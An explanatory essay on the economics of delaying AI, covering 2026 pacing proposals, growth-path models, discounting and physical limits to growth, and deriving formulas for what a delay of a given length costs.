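# What an AI slowdown costs if it moves the whole path of economic growth later

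## Growth paths and what a delay does to them

An AI slowdown is any measure that makes AI systems reach a given level of ability later than they otherwise would. If AI raises economic output, a slowdown makes people wait longer for whatever the extra output would have provided, from medicines to free time. One way to estimate the economic cost of that wait is to suppose that future growth follows the same path, but later.

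If an economy's output is 100 and grows by 5 percent a year, it reaches 105 after one year and about 110 after two. If governments instead hold AI back for the first year, and output stays at 100 until growth resumes where it stopped, output reaches 105 after two years and about 110 after three. Freezing the whole economy is a simplification, since much of it would keep growing without new AI. In every later year, output is where it would have been a year earlier without the delay. The cost of the delay is the sum of the yearly shortfalls, with later ones usually counting for less. That sum depends heavily on the shape of the growth path, because the shortfall fades away on some paths and keeps growing on others.

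### The slowdown proposals of 2026

Proposals to pause or slow AI go back at least to 2023, but in 2026 they reached company policy and draft legislation. In late July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing" AI development. A week later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, took pacing to mean controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability. They write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and they offered US regulators four options:

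- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, for example by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers
- minimum shares of computing power for customers (say 70 percent) and for openly published safety research (say 25 percent)
- a rule that companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months
- a cap on danger, such as 1 percent existential risk per company per month, with outside assessors doing the judging

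In a later proposal from the same group, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest capping the share of computing power that companies devote to making models more capable. They estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by about a year. This is their term for the runaway improvement they expect once AI does the work of improving AI. They call the estimate rough, and it covers AI capabilities rather than economic output, which may be delayed by a different amount.

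Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, came to a milder version of the same idea. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He argued that today's models are much more useful to study, and that "an extra year or two" spent on them could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The delay would also postpone the benefits he describes in the same essay, where he expects AI to speed up economic growth greatly and thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

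People disagree about how long a delay should last. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed limiting how fast AI improves itself but called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic's first step is to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. Häggström (2026) dismissed that wait as hopelessly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants a pause on AI research as soon as possible and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

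On November 19, three members of the House, two Democrats and a Republican, also published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents it as a set of federal safety requirements for frontier AI. The discussion draft that followed in early December goes further than rival bills in limiting the speed of AI development. It would let CAISI, a federal standards body, require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost at once.

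### Three growth paths

Output t years after the delay begins is y(t), and its level at the start is y0. Three simple growth paths cover most of the argument. In the examples below, all three start at 100 and initially grow at 5 percent a year.

Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year:

y(t) = y0 × e^(gt)

Here g is the growth rate, 5 percent in the example. Money left in a savings account at fixed interest grows this way. The curve continues forever and has no upper limit.

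Logistic growth begins almost exponentially and then levels off, because some limit such as land, energy or the laws of physics starts to bind:

y(t) = K / (1 + (K/y0 − 1) × e^(−rt))

K is the ceiling, the highest level of output that the limits allow, and r is the rate at which output would grow if there were no ceiling. In the example, K is 1,000, ten times the starting level of output, and r is about 5.6 percent, so output initially grows at 5 percent.

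Hyperbolic growth speeds up as output rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before:

y(t) = y0 × T / (T − t)

In the example, T is 20 years. Output takes ten years to go from 100 to 200, five more to reach 400, and another two and a half to reach 800. The intervals keep halving, so their total never exceeds 20 years, however many doublings there are. At year 20, the singular date, the formula gives infinite output.

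| Years from the start | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 165 | 162 | 200 |
| 15 | 212 | 204 | 400 |
| 19 | 259 | 242 | 2,000 |
| 40 | 739 | 506 | no value |
| 100 | 14,841 | 966 | no value |

The exponential and logistic columns are hard to tell apart for the first ten years. Someone who saw only that decade of data could not know whether output would level off at 1,000 or keep growing past 14,841.

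Whether growth is exponential or hyperbolic depends on how strongly output feeds back into its own growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, explains this for AI capability, but the same mathematics applies to output. If the yearly increase is proportional to the current level raised to some power, a power of exactly one gives exponential growth. Any power above one gives hyperbolic growth, with a singular date at which the level becomes infinite. This formula allows nothing in between, but the paper shows that others do. If the yearly increase is proportional to the level multiplied by its own logarithm, growth eventually outpaces every exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. The paper finds that the range between exponential and hyperbolic growth is narrow when current capability alone sets the speed of improvement.

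Modeling growth with a hyperbola doesn't require believing that output will become infinite. According to the Forethought paper, probably no one in the field expects that; the usual view is that the model stops matching reality before the singular date, perhaps because output reaches a ceiling. A hyperbola could still describe a short period better than an exponential does, and output could rise enormously in that period.

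### Discounting

Adding up shortfalls that fall in different years requires a decision about how much the later ones count. Discounting gives a benefit less weight the further off it is, at a yearly rate written ρ. With ρ at 3 percent:

At a discount rate of 3% a year, 100 units of output ten years from now count as 100 × e^(−0.03 × 10) ≈ 74 units today, and 100 units a hundred years from now count as 100 × e^(−0.03 × 100) ≈ 5.

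Economists discount future benefits for several reasons, which the philosopher Toby Ord reviews in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. Money received early can earn a return in the meantime, and people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will do less for them. These are good reasons to discount money, but they don't apply to well-being itself, so an analyst who adds up well-being directly needs another reason to discount the future. One possible reason is a plain preference for having good things sooner. Ord rejects this where the benefits go to other people, because a year of happiness is worth the same whenever the person who enjoys it lives. Another is the risk that nobody will be around to benefit. Ord accepts that this risk matters but would model it explicitly instead of including it in a fixed discount rate.

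The choice between a discount rate of zero and one of 3 percent can decide the whole question, as the example of the hundredth year suggests. But if the annual shortfall grows by 5 percent a year and the discount rate is 3 percent, each year's discounted shortfall is still larger than the last, and the total grows without limit unless the future ends.

### The pure time shift

A pure time shift is a delay of d years after which the economy follows its original path exactly. Output stays at y0 until the delay is over, and from then on

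delayed output at date t = y(t − d)

Every level of output still arrives, and each arrives d years late.

A delay can move a whole development path later without changing its shape, at least in a model. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes an AI lab that does only safety research for a while and then repeats the path it would have followed at full speed. In Gan's scenario, the lab's computing power quadruples every year, and at full speed the lab spends half of it on making models more capable. A lab that starts a year late has four times the computing power it would have had at the same stage, so it can repeat the full-speed path by spending one eighth of its computing power on capabilities instead of half. It then reaches every milestone exactly twelve months late. The delay is a pure shift only if the lab keeps to one eighth, because going back to half would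 make up some of the lost time.

A shift and a lower growth rate can look the same for a while. Suppose growth on the exponential path drops from 5 to 4.5 percent and stays there. After ten years output is 4.9 percent below the original path, the same shortfall that a one-year shift causes. After a hundred years it is 39 percent below, whereas after a shift it would still be 4.9 percent below. With slower growth the delay also gets longer, so a level that would have taken a hundred years to reach takes 111.

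*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht 2026) contrasts a pause, which halts progress and later resumes it, with pacing, which means choosing a speed and "flattening the curve". A pause is closer to a pure time shift. A pacing measure, such as a minimum share of computing power for customers, acts more like a lower growth rate while it is in force. Even a pause might not be a pure shift, since Leicht expects progress to resume from a worse position than the one it stopped in.

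A level loss leaves output a fixed percentage lower for good. On an exponential path this is equivalent to a shift, because being a year behind always means being 4.9 percent behind. The two differ on the other paths. An economy that permanently loses 5 percent of its output levels off at 950, while a delayed one still eventually reaches 1,000. On the hyperbolic path, a shift moves the singular date by exactly d years, but a permanent loss does not change it.

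Finally, a slowdown might change where the path leads. People like Amodei want one because the extra time could help avoid a disaster. In Gan's illustrative scenario, going at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. If the lab spends a year on safety research alone and then follows the same path with all its spare computing power going into safety, the chance falls to 8 percent, even when safety research is only about two thirds as productive as Gan's main case assumes. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. Gan built the scenario on the AI Futures Project's judgments rather than measurements, so the numbers illustrate the tradeoff but don't predict the outcome. Treating a slowdown as a pure time shift leaves out this change in risk. It measures only the loss from waiting, and anyone deciding whether a slowdown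 is worthwhile has to weigh that loss against any safety gained.

### How the gap behaves on each path

The output gap at date t is the original path minus the delayed one, y(t) − y(t − d). That is simply the amount by which the original path rose over the last d years. It equals d times the average slope of the path over those years, and if the slope does not change much in that time,

gap at date t ≈ d × slope of the original path at date t

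A delay therefore costs most, at any given date, where the path is steepest. For a delay of one year the example paths give these gaps, with the percentage of original output in brackets:

| Years from the start | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 (4.9%) | 7 (4.6%) | 18 (9.1%) |
| 15 | 10 (4.9%) | 9 (4.4%) | 67 (16.7%) |
| 19 | 13 (4.9%) | 10 (4.1%) | 1,000 (50%) |
| 40 | 36 (4.9%) | 14 (2.7%) | no value |
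| 100 | 724 (4.9%) | 2 (0.2%) | no value |

On the logistic path, the gap widens until output is about halfway to the ceiling, around year 40, and then narrows. By year 100 the original path has almost stopped rising, so being a year behind makes almost no difference.

On the exponential path, the gap stays at 4.9 percent forever. Because the economy keeps growing, that 4.9 percent amounts to more and more output.

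On the hyperbolic path the gap widens in every sense. One year before the singular date the delayed economy produces half of what the original one would have. About five weeks before it, the original path stands at 20,000 and the delayed path at roughly 1,800. From there the original path climbs past any number one cares to name, while the delayed path is still near 2,000, so the gap has no upper limit. (The rule of thumb fails this close to the singular date because the slope changes so quickly. At year 19 it predicts a gap of 2,000, twice the true figure.)

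Much of the disagreement about what a slowdown would cost comes from different assumptions in this calculation about the growth path and how to measure the benefit. On the exponential path, the gap grows about ninetyfold between year 10 and year 100 if we count units of output, but stays the same if we assume that losing 4.9 percent of one's income hurts equally at any level of wealth.

The cost of a delay also depends on when the future ends. Ord measures the worth of the future as the area under a curve of value over time, and the worth of a change as the area between the old curve and the new one. If the end date is fixed, a one-year delay in effect replaces the last year of the original path, which is the richest year on a growing path, with an extra year at the starting level. If the end also comes a year later, the world still gets the whole original path, but a year late.

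## The general formula for the cost of a shift

Each gap in the last table covers a single year. Finding the total cost of a delay doesn't require calculating every gap, because the delayed path is the original path with a flat stretch in front of it, so its value follows from the value of the original.

### Deriving the formula

Let V be the discounted value of the original path:

V = ∫ e^(−ρt) × y(t) dt, from t = 0 to infinity

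The integral sign means adding up output over all future dates, after multiplying the output at each date by its discount factor.

For example, an economy might produce 100 units a year for ten years, until a new technology permanently doubles its output to 200. With ρ at 2 percent, V is about 9,094. If everything stops for a year and then resumes, the technology arrives in year 11 instead.

The delayed path has two parts. During the wait, output stays at y0. A stream of y0 that lasted forever would be worth y0/ρ, which is 5,000 in the example. The wait covers only the first d years of that stream, so it is worth

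y0 × (1 − e^(−ρd)) / ρ

For a one-year wait that comes to 99. Then the economy goes through the original path from the beginning, as the AI lab does in the scenario by Gan, who calls the condition for an exact repeat the "replay identity". Everything on the path now comes d years later, so the path is worth e^(−ρd) × V, or 8,914. The two parts add up to 9,013, which is 81 less than V. In general:

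cost = V − y0(1 − e^(−ρd))/ρ − e^(−ρd)V = (1 − e^(−ρd)) × (V − y0/ρ)

We can check the 81 directly. The two economies differ only between year 10 and year 11, when the original produces 200 and the delayed one still produces 100. A shortfall of 100 units that far in the future is equivalent to losing 81 today.

The factor V − y0/ρ is the value of the whole transition. It compares the original path with a world in which output stays at y0 forever, so it measures what all future growth is worth. In the example it is 4,094. The other factor, 1 − e^(−ρd), is the share of that value lost by waiting:

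| Discount rate | 1-year delay | 10-year delay | 50-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 2% | 2.0% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 39% | 92% |

The shape of the growth path affects only the value of the transition, V, and the length of the delay affects only the share of V that is lost. With a discount rate of 2 percent, a ten-year delay therefore costs about nine times as much as a one-year delay on any path where V is finite. No delay can cost more than V, the loss if growth never resumes.

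Delay costs more for people who discount the future less, even though the table shows them losing a smaller share of the transition's value. If the discount rate in the example falls from 5 to 2 percent, the share lost in a one-year delay drops from 4.9 to 2.0 percent, but the value of the transition rises from 1,213 to 4,094, so the cost rises from 59 to 81. As the discount rate approaches zero, the cost approaches 100, the full undiscounted shortfall.

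Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) argues that if analysts discount well-being itself, the case for faster progress becomes partly a case for impatience. The example shows that the cost doesn't come only from impatience, at least if the delay doesn't also postpone the end of the future.

Nobody knows in advance exactly how long a slowdown will last, so the formula should use the average value of e^(−ρd) over the possible lengths. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) works out this average for a wait that is equally likely to end at any moment, however long it has already lasted. If λ is the yearly rate at which such waits end, the average is λ/(λ + ρ). With a discount rate of 2 percent, an uncertain delay that lasts ten years on average costs 16.7 percent of the transition, slightly less than the 18.1 percent for a delay of exactly ten years. Each extra year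 of waiting adds a little less cost than the one before, so the added cost of longer delays doesn't fully offset the lower cost of shorter ones.

Commey's model of developers who withhold an AI system from the public shows that a single policy can delay different groups by different amounts. In the baseline case, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to get an adequate substitute, while ordinary defenders take about 1.43 years. Using one value of d for a whole economy leaves out differences like this.

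### Adding up later growth

For a short delay, 1 − e^(−ρd) is very close to ρd, and the formula becomes

cost ≈ d × (ρV − y0)

The term ρV is the constant yearly output that would be worth as much as the whole original path. In the example, it is 182. A one-year delay costs about as much as getting an output of 100 instead of 182 for one year.

There is another way to write the same cost, which makes it clearer where the loss comes from. Let y′(t) be the slope of the original path, meaning the rate at which output is rising at date t. Integration by parts, a standard rule of calculus, gives

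∫ e^(−ρt) × y′(t) dt = [e^(−ρt) × y(t)] + ρ ∫ e^(−ρt) × y(t) dt = −y0 + ρV

The expression in square brackets is its value in the infinite future minus its value today. Today it equals y0. On a growing path with a finite V, it shrinks to zero in the distant future, because discounting eventually outruns growth. That leaves −y0, and so

cost ≈ d × ∫ e^(−ρt) × y′(t) dt

The cost of a short delay of d years is about d times the discounted sum of all later growth, because people go without each increase in output for d years. This takes the earlier rule, that the gap is about d times the slope, and adds it up over all dates. The example has only one increase, of 100 units in year 10, which is worth 82 after discounting, close to the exact cost of 81.

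The approximation gets worse as the delay gets longer. The exact formula replaces d with (1 − e^(−ρd))/ρ, the discounted length of the delay. When ρ is 2 percent, a one-year delay counts as 0.99 years and a ten-year delay as 9.06. In the example, the exact cost of a ten-year delay is 742, while the approximation gives 819, about 10 percent too much.

Current output affects the cost of a freeze only through its effect on later growth. A rich economy that has stopped growing loses nothing from a freeze, while a poor one about to grow rapidly could lose a great deal. The cost also depends on when the freeze starts. In the example, a freeze that began in year 12, after the technology had arrived, would cost nothing.

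### "Postponed" and "permanently lower"

On an exponential path, V equals y0/(ρ − g) if the discount rate is higher than the growth rate. Otherwise, V is infinite and the formula gives no answer. The path from the earlier examples starts at 100 and grows by 5 percent a year. With a discount rate of 6 percent, V is 10,000, the value of the transition is 8,333, and a one-year delay costs 485, or almost five years of current output.

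Only about 2 of those 485 units are lost during the frozen year itself. Nearly all of the cost comes later, when the economy is growing at its normal rate again but from a lower base. After the wait,

delayed output at date t = y0 × e^(g(t − d)) = e^(−gd) × y(t)

A shift of d years is therefore identical to a permanent level loss of 1 − e^(−gd), which is 4.9 percent for a one-year delay and 39 percent for a ten-year delay.

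On an exponential path, delaying growth by a year is therefore the same as making the economy 4.9 percent smaller forever than it would have been. A supporter of a slowdown might say that it takes nothing away and only postpones everything by a year, while an opponent might cite the permanent 4.9 percent loss. They could still agree on output in every future year, and neither description shows how bad the loss is.

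How bad it is depends a lot on the discount rate. For a short delay on this path,

cost ≈ d × y0 × g / (ρ − g)

The gap between the discount rate and the growth rate is in the denominator, so a small change in either rate can change the cost a lot. Raising the discount rate from 6 to 8 percent cuts the cost of a one-year delay from 485 to 160.

Economic historians have also translated level losses into delays. The best-known case is Robert Fogel's *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), which estimated how much poorer the United States would have been in 1890 without railroads. In a review essay, the economic historian Lance Davis summarized the book's main conclusion by saying that without railroads, Americans would have reached the average income of January 1, 1890 by March 31 of the same year.

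A permanent loss of a fraction x of output is equivalent to a delay of d = −ln(1 − x)/g, where ln is the natural logarithm and g is the growth rate. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago puts earlier estimates of the loss at 2.7 or 3.2 percent of GDP. If output grows by 4 percent a year, those losses equal a delay of eight to ten months. A three-month delay therefore looks too short for those estimates and would fit a loss of about 1 percent.

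The institute also summarizes newer research that puts the loss at 25 percent, or about seven years of growth at the same rate. This estimate is much larger because it counts not only cheaper transport but also the gains from railroads letting firms expand when they had been producing too little, for example because they couldn't get enough capital. Estimating the loss is much harder than converting it from a percentage to years, which is simple arithmetic.

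The conversion also depends on growth staying constant. Being a year behind means being 2 percent poorer when growth is 2 percent, and 26 percent poorer when growth is 30 percent.

### Utility instead of output

The derivation holds for quantities other than output. For example, y(t) can be utility, a measure of how well off people are, provided that utility at each date depends only on conditions at that date and that V is finite. The cost is then the same share of the transition from today's utility to future utility.

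Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add up discounted utility in this way to ask how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting in return for faster growth. They compare futures with and without transformative AI, meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people. They assume growth of 1.75 percent a year without such AI. With it, they expect something like 20 to 30 percent, the historical growth rate of computing power, and they test values from 5 to 40 percent.

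In their model, a number θ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If consumption grows exponentially at rate g, the total is finite only if

ρ > (1 − θ) × g

With θ at 0.7 and growth at 30 percent, total discounted utility is finite only if the discount rate is above 9 percent, and the highest rate Growiec and Prettner try is 5 percent. With θ at 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds the same utility for a rich person as for a poor one. The total is then finite at any positive discount rate, however fast the exponential growth. Growiec and Prettner prefer values of θ above 1, which put an upper limit on utility.

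Estimating the cost of extinction requires deciding how good life is in absolute terms, so Growiec and Prettner set the utility of being dead at zero. Estimating the cost of a delay doesn't require this choice, because only the improvement over today's level matters. Adding a constant to utility at every date raises the value of the original path and the value of staying at today's level by the same amount, so the constant cancels out.

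Under logarithmic utility, the cost of freezing an economy that grows at rate g is

cost = (1 − e^(−ρd)) × g / ρ²

The result is in units of utility, which are hard to picture, but it can be restated as the permanent cut in consumption, starting today, that would be equally bad. If growth is 30 percent and the discount rate is 3 percent, a one-year freeze is as bad as a permanent cut of 26 percent. The discount rate barely affects this figure, which is also about 26 percent at a rate of 0.2 percent and about 25 percent at 5 percent. A lower discount rate increases the utility lost from the delay, but it increases the loss from the permanent cut by almost the same factor.

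### What keeps growing during the wait

So far we have assumed that all growth stops during the delay. Ord does the same, holding the path flat at its current level, which keeps the algebra simple.

An alternative is to delay only AI's contribution and let ordinary growth of, say, 2 percent a year continue. Suppose AI multiplies whatever the rest of the economy produces. When the wait is over, the economy then follows the original path from a higher starting point:

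delayed output at date t = e^(nd) × y(t − d)

Here n is the rate of ordinary growth. Working through the same steps as before gives

cost = (1 − e^(−(ρ − n)d)) × (V − y0/(ρ − n))

This is the original formula with ρ − n in place of ρ, and it requires the discount rate to be higher than n. The comparison is now with a world that grows at its ordinary rate forever but never gets the new AI. That world is better than one that stops growing, so less value is at stake.

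For the path that grows by 5 percent a year, with 2 points of ordinary growth and a discount rate of 6 percent, the two conventions give these results:

| | 1-year delay | 10-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| **All growth frozen** | | |
| Discounted cost | 485 | 3,760 |
| Permanent loss of output | 4.9% | 39% |
| **Only AI's contribution delayed** | | |
| Discounted cost | 294 | 2,473 |
| Permanent loss of output | 3.0% | 26% |

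Assuming that a delay freezes all growth, rather than only AI's contribution, makes a one-year delay look about 65 percent more expensive. The gap between the two estimates is larger when AI contributes a smaller share of growth. If the economy grows exponentially, at rate g with AI and n without it, freezing all growth multiplies the estimated cost of a short delay by g/(g − n). If AI raises growth only from 2 to 3 percent, the estimate triples. If AI raises growth from 2 to 30 percent, the choice hardly matters, because almost all of the growth comes from AI.

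The growth rates in Growiec and Prettner's paper show the same pattern. With logarithmic utility, a discount rate of 3 percent and ordinary growth of 1.75 percent, a one-year delay is as bad as the following permanent cuts in consumption:

| Growth with AI | All growth frozen | Only AI's contribution delayed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 17.9% | 16.5% |
| 30% | 25.6% | 24.3% |

For most slowdown proposals, assuming that only AI's contribution is delayed seems more realistic than assuming the whole path is. This assumption may overstate the loss if companies keep finding new uses for the models they already have, since some of AI's contribution would then arrive on time. It could understate the loss if ordinary growth has come to depend on new AI. It also needs adjusting for a path with a ceiling, because ordinary growth during the delay can bring the economy closer to the ceiling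 but can't raise it.

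## The view that delay only postpones: growth toward a ceiling

If growth eventually stops, a delayed economy catches up. On the logistic path in the earlier tables, a one-year delay leaves output 4.6 percent below the undelayed path after ten years but only 0.2 percent below it after a hundred. Some people who care mainly about the distant future conclude that the speed of progress matters much less than it seems.

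### Christiano's argument

In *How useful is “Progress”?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2013) argued that faster progress changes how soon the world gets where it is going, but not where it ends up. Getting there sooner doesn't make the world much better unless we are in a hurry. By the same reasoning, slower progress doesn't make it much worse.

Proponents of this view accept that progress has been very good for people. Better technology improves life immediately and helps people invent the next technology. But they argue that this progress must eventually end. Once people have discovered nearly everything useful and are using their resources about as well as physics allows, whether their ancestors got there a year earlier or later no longer affects anyone's standard of living. Most of history could still lie ahead at that point, since the Sun will last for billions of years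 and growth at today's pace probably can't last for ten thousand.

Suppose the world of 1800 had turned overnight into the world of 1900. The next hundred years would have been much better to live through. After that, the same things would have happened as in our own history, only a century sooner, and people living thousands of years later would see no difference.

This reasoning only works if growth stops when the economy reaches a certain level, rather than on a certain date. If something were going to halt progress in 2100 no matter what, an economy that was a year behind then would stay behind forever. It's hard to think of a likely cause for such a halt. The timing of asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions doesn't depend on the economy, but large ones are rare. Most things that could end growth, such as running out of discoveries or fighting a catastrophic war with new weapons,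 depend on what people have already developed, so a delay would probably postpone them too.

### Atoms and energy

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Limits to growth* (2009) that today's growth rates can't physically continue for another ten thousand years. *The future of growth* (Vinding, 2020) quotes his calculation. The world economy doubles roughly every fifteen years, and at that rate it would grow by a factor of 10^200 in ten thousand years. Our galaxy contains about 10^70 atoms, so even if people could use all of them, each atom would have to support an economy equivalent to 10^140 people at today's standard of living.

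In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky gets a similar result with slower growth. At 2 percent a year, the economy would be 3 × 10^70 times its present size in 8,200 years, which is more than one of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy. Nobody could have left the galaxy by then, because even light would take longer. An economy that doubled every year could keep that up for at most about 250 years, and one that doubled every month for at most about 20.

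In *Limits to economic growth*, the physicist Thomas Murphy starts from energy use and finds much earlier limits. Humanity uses about 18 trillion watts. If that keeps growing by 2.3 percent a year, close to the historical rate, it multiplies by ten every century. In just over 400 years, people would use more power than the Earth receives from the Sun, and in 1,300 years, more than the Sun produces. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, so the Earth's surface would also reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. Murphy expects growth in energy use to stop long before then, and points out that it has already been slowing for fifty years.

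### Can value grow without matter?

These calculations show that people can't keep using more atoms and energy. They don't directly show that the economy can't keep growing, because output measures the value of goods and services to people rather than their weight.

Hanson's post was a reply to another economist, Bryan Caplan, who had made this objection on Econlib (2009). Caplan expected good virtual reality within a century. He argued that each of us could then preside over a simulated utopia, and he saw no reason why growth of 1 percent or even 10 percent couldn't go on forever inside the simulations. Hanson thought virtual experiences might be very enjoyable, but probably not enjoyable enough to account for such growth.

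How enjoyable would they have to be? Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, imagines a single experience worth 10^71 times everything the world now produces in a year. A person who valued it that much, and who was indifferent to risk, would accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of having it. Karnofsky then tries a different route. He imagines a year in which every second is worth as much as the world's current annual output, and gives that year to as many people as there are atoms in the galaxy. Growth of 2 percent would reach even this total in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky says 9,150, but he uses ten times too many seconds in a year. At 2 percent growth, a tenfold error is only worth about 116 years.)

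Karnofsky concedes that this isn't a proof. Physics limits how many different states a region of space can be in but, as a commenter on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias pointed out, not how much those states are worth. Hanson later qualified the claim in his book *The Age of Em*, calling a million more years of growth physically impossible "at least for value gains of human-like psychologies" (quoted in Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*).

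Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, try to close this gap. They argue that whoever does the valuing also has to be made of matter, and that a physical brain can distinguish only a finite number of levels of value. If they are right, value of any kind has an upper limit, but the limit could be so high that it doesn't affect growth in practice.

Their argument about economic growth is more useful here. Nothing travels faster than light, so the amount of matter within reach can grow at most with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential. They make the very generous assumption that people turn the whole galaxy into human beings, each producing 10^100 dollars' worth of value a year. Reaching that output over 100,000 years would still take annual growth of only 0.3 percent.

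Growth with the cube of time differs slightly from growth toward a ceiling, because the gap left by a one-year delay keeps widening in units of output. The gap shrinks as a percentage, from about 3 percent after 100 years to 0.03 percent after 10,000. According to Sandberg and Manheim, the expansion of the universe probably limits how much matter anyone can reach, so there would eventually be a ceiling, though a very distant one.

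### How soon growth might level off

Murphy thinks the ceiling is much closer. He accepts that some activities, such as counselling or trading fine art, use very little energy, so the economy could keep growing for a while after energy use levels off. But suppose physical goods make up half the economy at that point, and total output keeps growing tenfold every century. Their share would fall to 5 percent after 100 years and 0.5 percent after 200. Food and fuel would cost next to nothing, even though everyone needed them and nobody could produce more. One rich person could then buy the whole supply and raise the price.

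Murphy concludes that the physical share has to stop falling somewhere. If it stops at 25 percent, his illustrative figure, the economy can at most double after energy use levels off.

Abbot and Malani reply in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (2025) that the limit could be much further away. From 1965 to 2020, output per unit of energy rose by 1.2 percent a year. If that continues and the population stays constant, income per person can grow by 1.2 percent a year without using more energy. If income grows by 1.73 percent instead, as it did over the same period, energy use rises by only 0.53 percent a year. The world would then take 1,500 to 2,000 years to become uninhabitably hot, instead of 300 or 400.

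Their data on land fit poorly with Murphy's argument. The amount of land in use hardly changed between 1960 and 2016, but output per unit of land rose by 3.85 percent a year, about eightfold in total. An economy can evidently grow a lot on a fixed amount of an essential input, at least for half a century.

It's less clear that it can do so for 1,500 years. Improving by 1.2 percent a year for that long would multiply the output from each unit of energy by about 60 million. Engineering efficiency can't improve nearly that much. Murphy notes that electric motors are already 80 to 90 percent efficient and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light. Almost all of the gain would have to come from people placing more and more value on things that use little energy, which brings back Caplan's argument.

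Abbot and Malani don't claim to know the date either. In a second model, they let discoveries become harder to make as technology improves, and the result depends heavily on how fast the difficulty rises. With the number that controls this set to 0.9, the economy never reaches the heat limit, but with it set to 1.1, the economy gets there in less than 200 years. The industry estimates they use range from 0.9 to 7.2. They consider only an economy confined to Earth, and note that moving industry into space would avoid the heat problem.

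Curtis and Lugauer (2025), in *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, reach a conclusion related to Murphy's view that growth has limits. In their model, waste heat damages production, so long-run growth continues only if people find some way to deal with the heat.

The evidence that growth must slow within ten thousand years or so seems strong, despite Caplan's objection, but the evidence for a ceiling within the next few centuries is much weaker. Christiano's argument requires only the first claim, because ten thousand years is still short compared with how long civilization could last.

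### The total gap without discounting

Suppose, then, that output does level off at a ceiling K. We can find the total cost of a delay by choosing some date H, long after both paths have levelled off, and adding up all output until then. The delayed economy spends d extra years at its starting level, y0. It therefore has no time for the last d years of the original path before H, and in those years output is K. Everything else is the same on both paths, so

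total gap = ∫ y(t) dt from H − d to H, minus d × y0 = d × (K − y0)

The economy in the earlier tables starts at 100 and levels off at 1,000. A one-year delay reduces its total output by 900 units, or nine years of present output, though the loss in any one year never exceeds about 14 units.

The speed of the climb doesn't appear in the formula. On a graph of both paths, the area between them can be cut into thin horizontal strips, one for each level of output. The delayed economy reaches every level d years late, so every strip is d years long. The strips are stacked from y0 up to K, so their total area is d × (K − y0). A faster climb makes the gap in output larger but also briefer, which leaves the total unchanged. Booms and crashes along the way don't change the total either, as long as output ends up at K.

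In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill state the same result for progress that moves in steps. Advancing progress by one period is worth the length of the period times the difference in value between the last period and the first. Like the formula above, this assumes that history ends on the same date either way.

The length of time spent at the ceiling doesn't appear in the formula either, which is the best reason for treating a delay as a minor loss. If the economy stays at its ceiling for a million years, a one-year delay loses about a millionth of all future output. A change that affects the whole million years can matter far more. If a one-year slowdown raised the ceiling by just 0.001 percent, the gain would equal ten years of output at the ceiling, while the loss from the delay would be less than one year's.

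### A worked example with discounting

With a discount rate, it matters when each increase in output would have arrived. For a short delay,

cost ≈ d × (K − y0) × average discount factor

This is the earlier rule for short delays, rewritten for a path that rises by K − y0 in total. The average covers the whole rise, so the path's shape affects the cost only by determining when the increases arrive.

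For example, suppose AI raises output from 1 to 100, and half of the increase has arrived after 20 years:

y(t) = 1 + 99 / (1 + e^(−0.4(t − 20)))

This is a logistic curve added to an economy that would otherwise stay at 1, which lets us choose the midpoint and the steepness separately. The steepness is 0.4, so output is still only 2.8 in year 10 but reaches 98 by year 30. (The formula actually gives 1.03 at the start, which is close enough.)

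Without discounting, a one-year delay costs 100 − 1 = 99 years of present output. At a discount rate of 2 percent, the average discount factor is 0.673, which lowers the cost to 66.6 years. Using the exact length of a discounted year, 0.99, gives 65.9, or about 66 years.

| Years from the start | Original output at the end | Total gap | Discounted gap |
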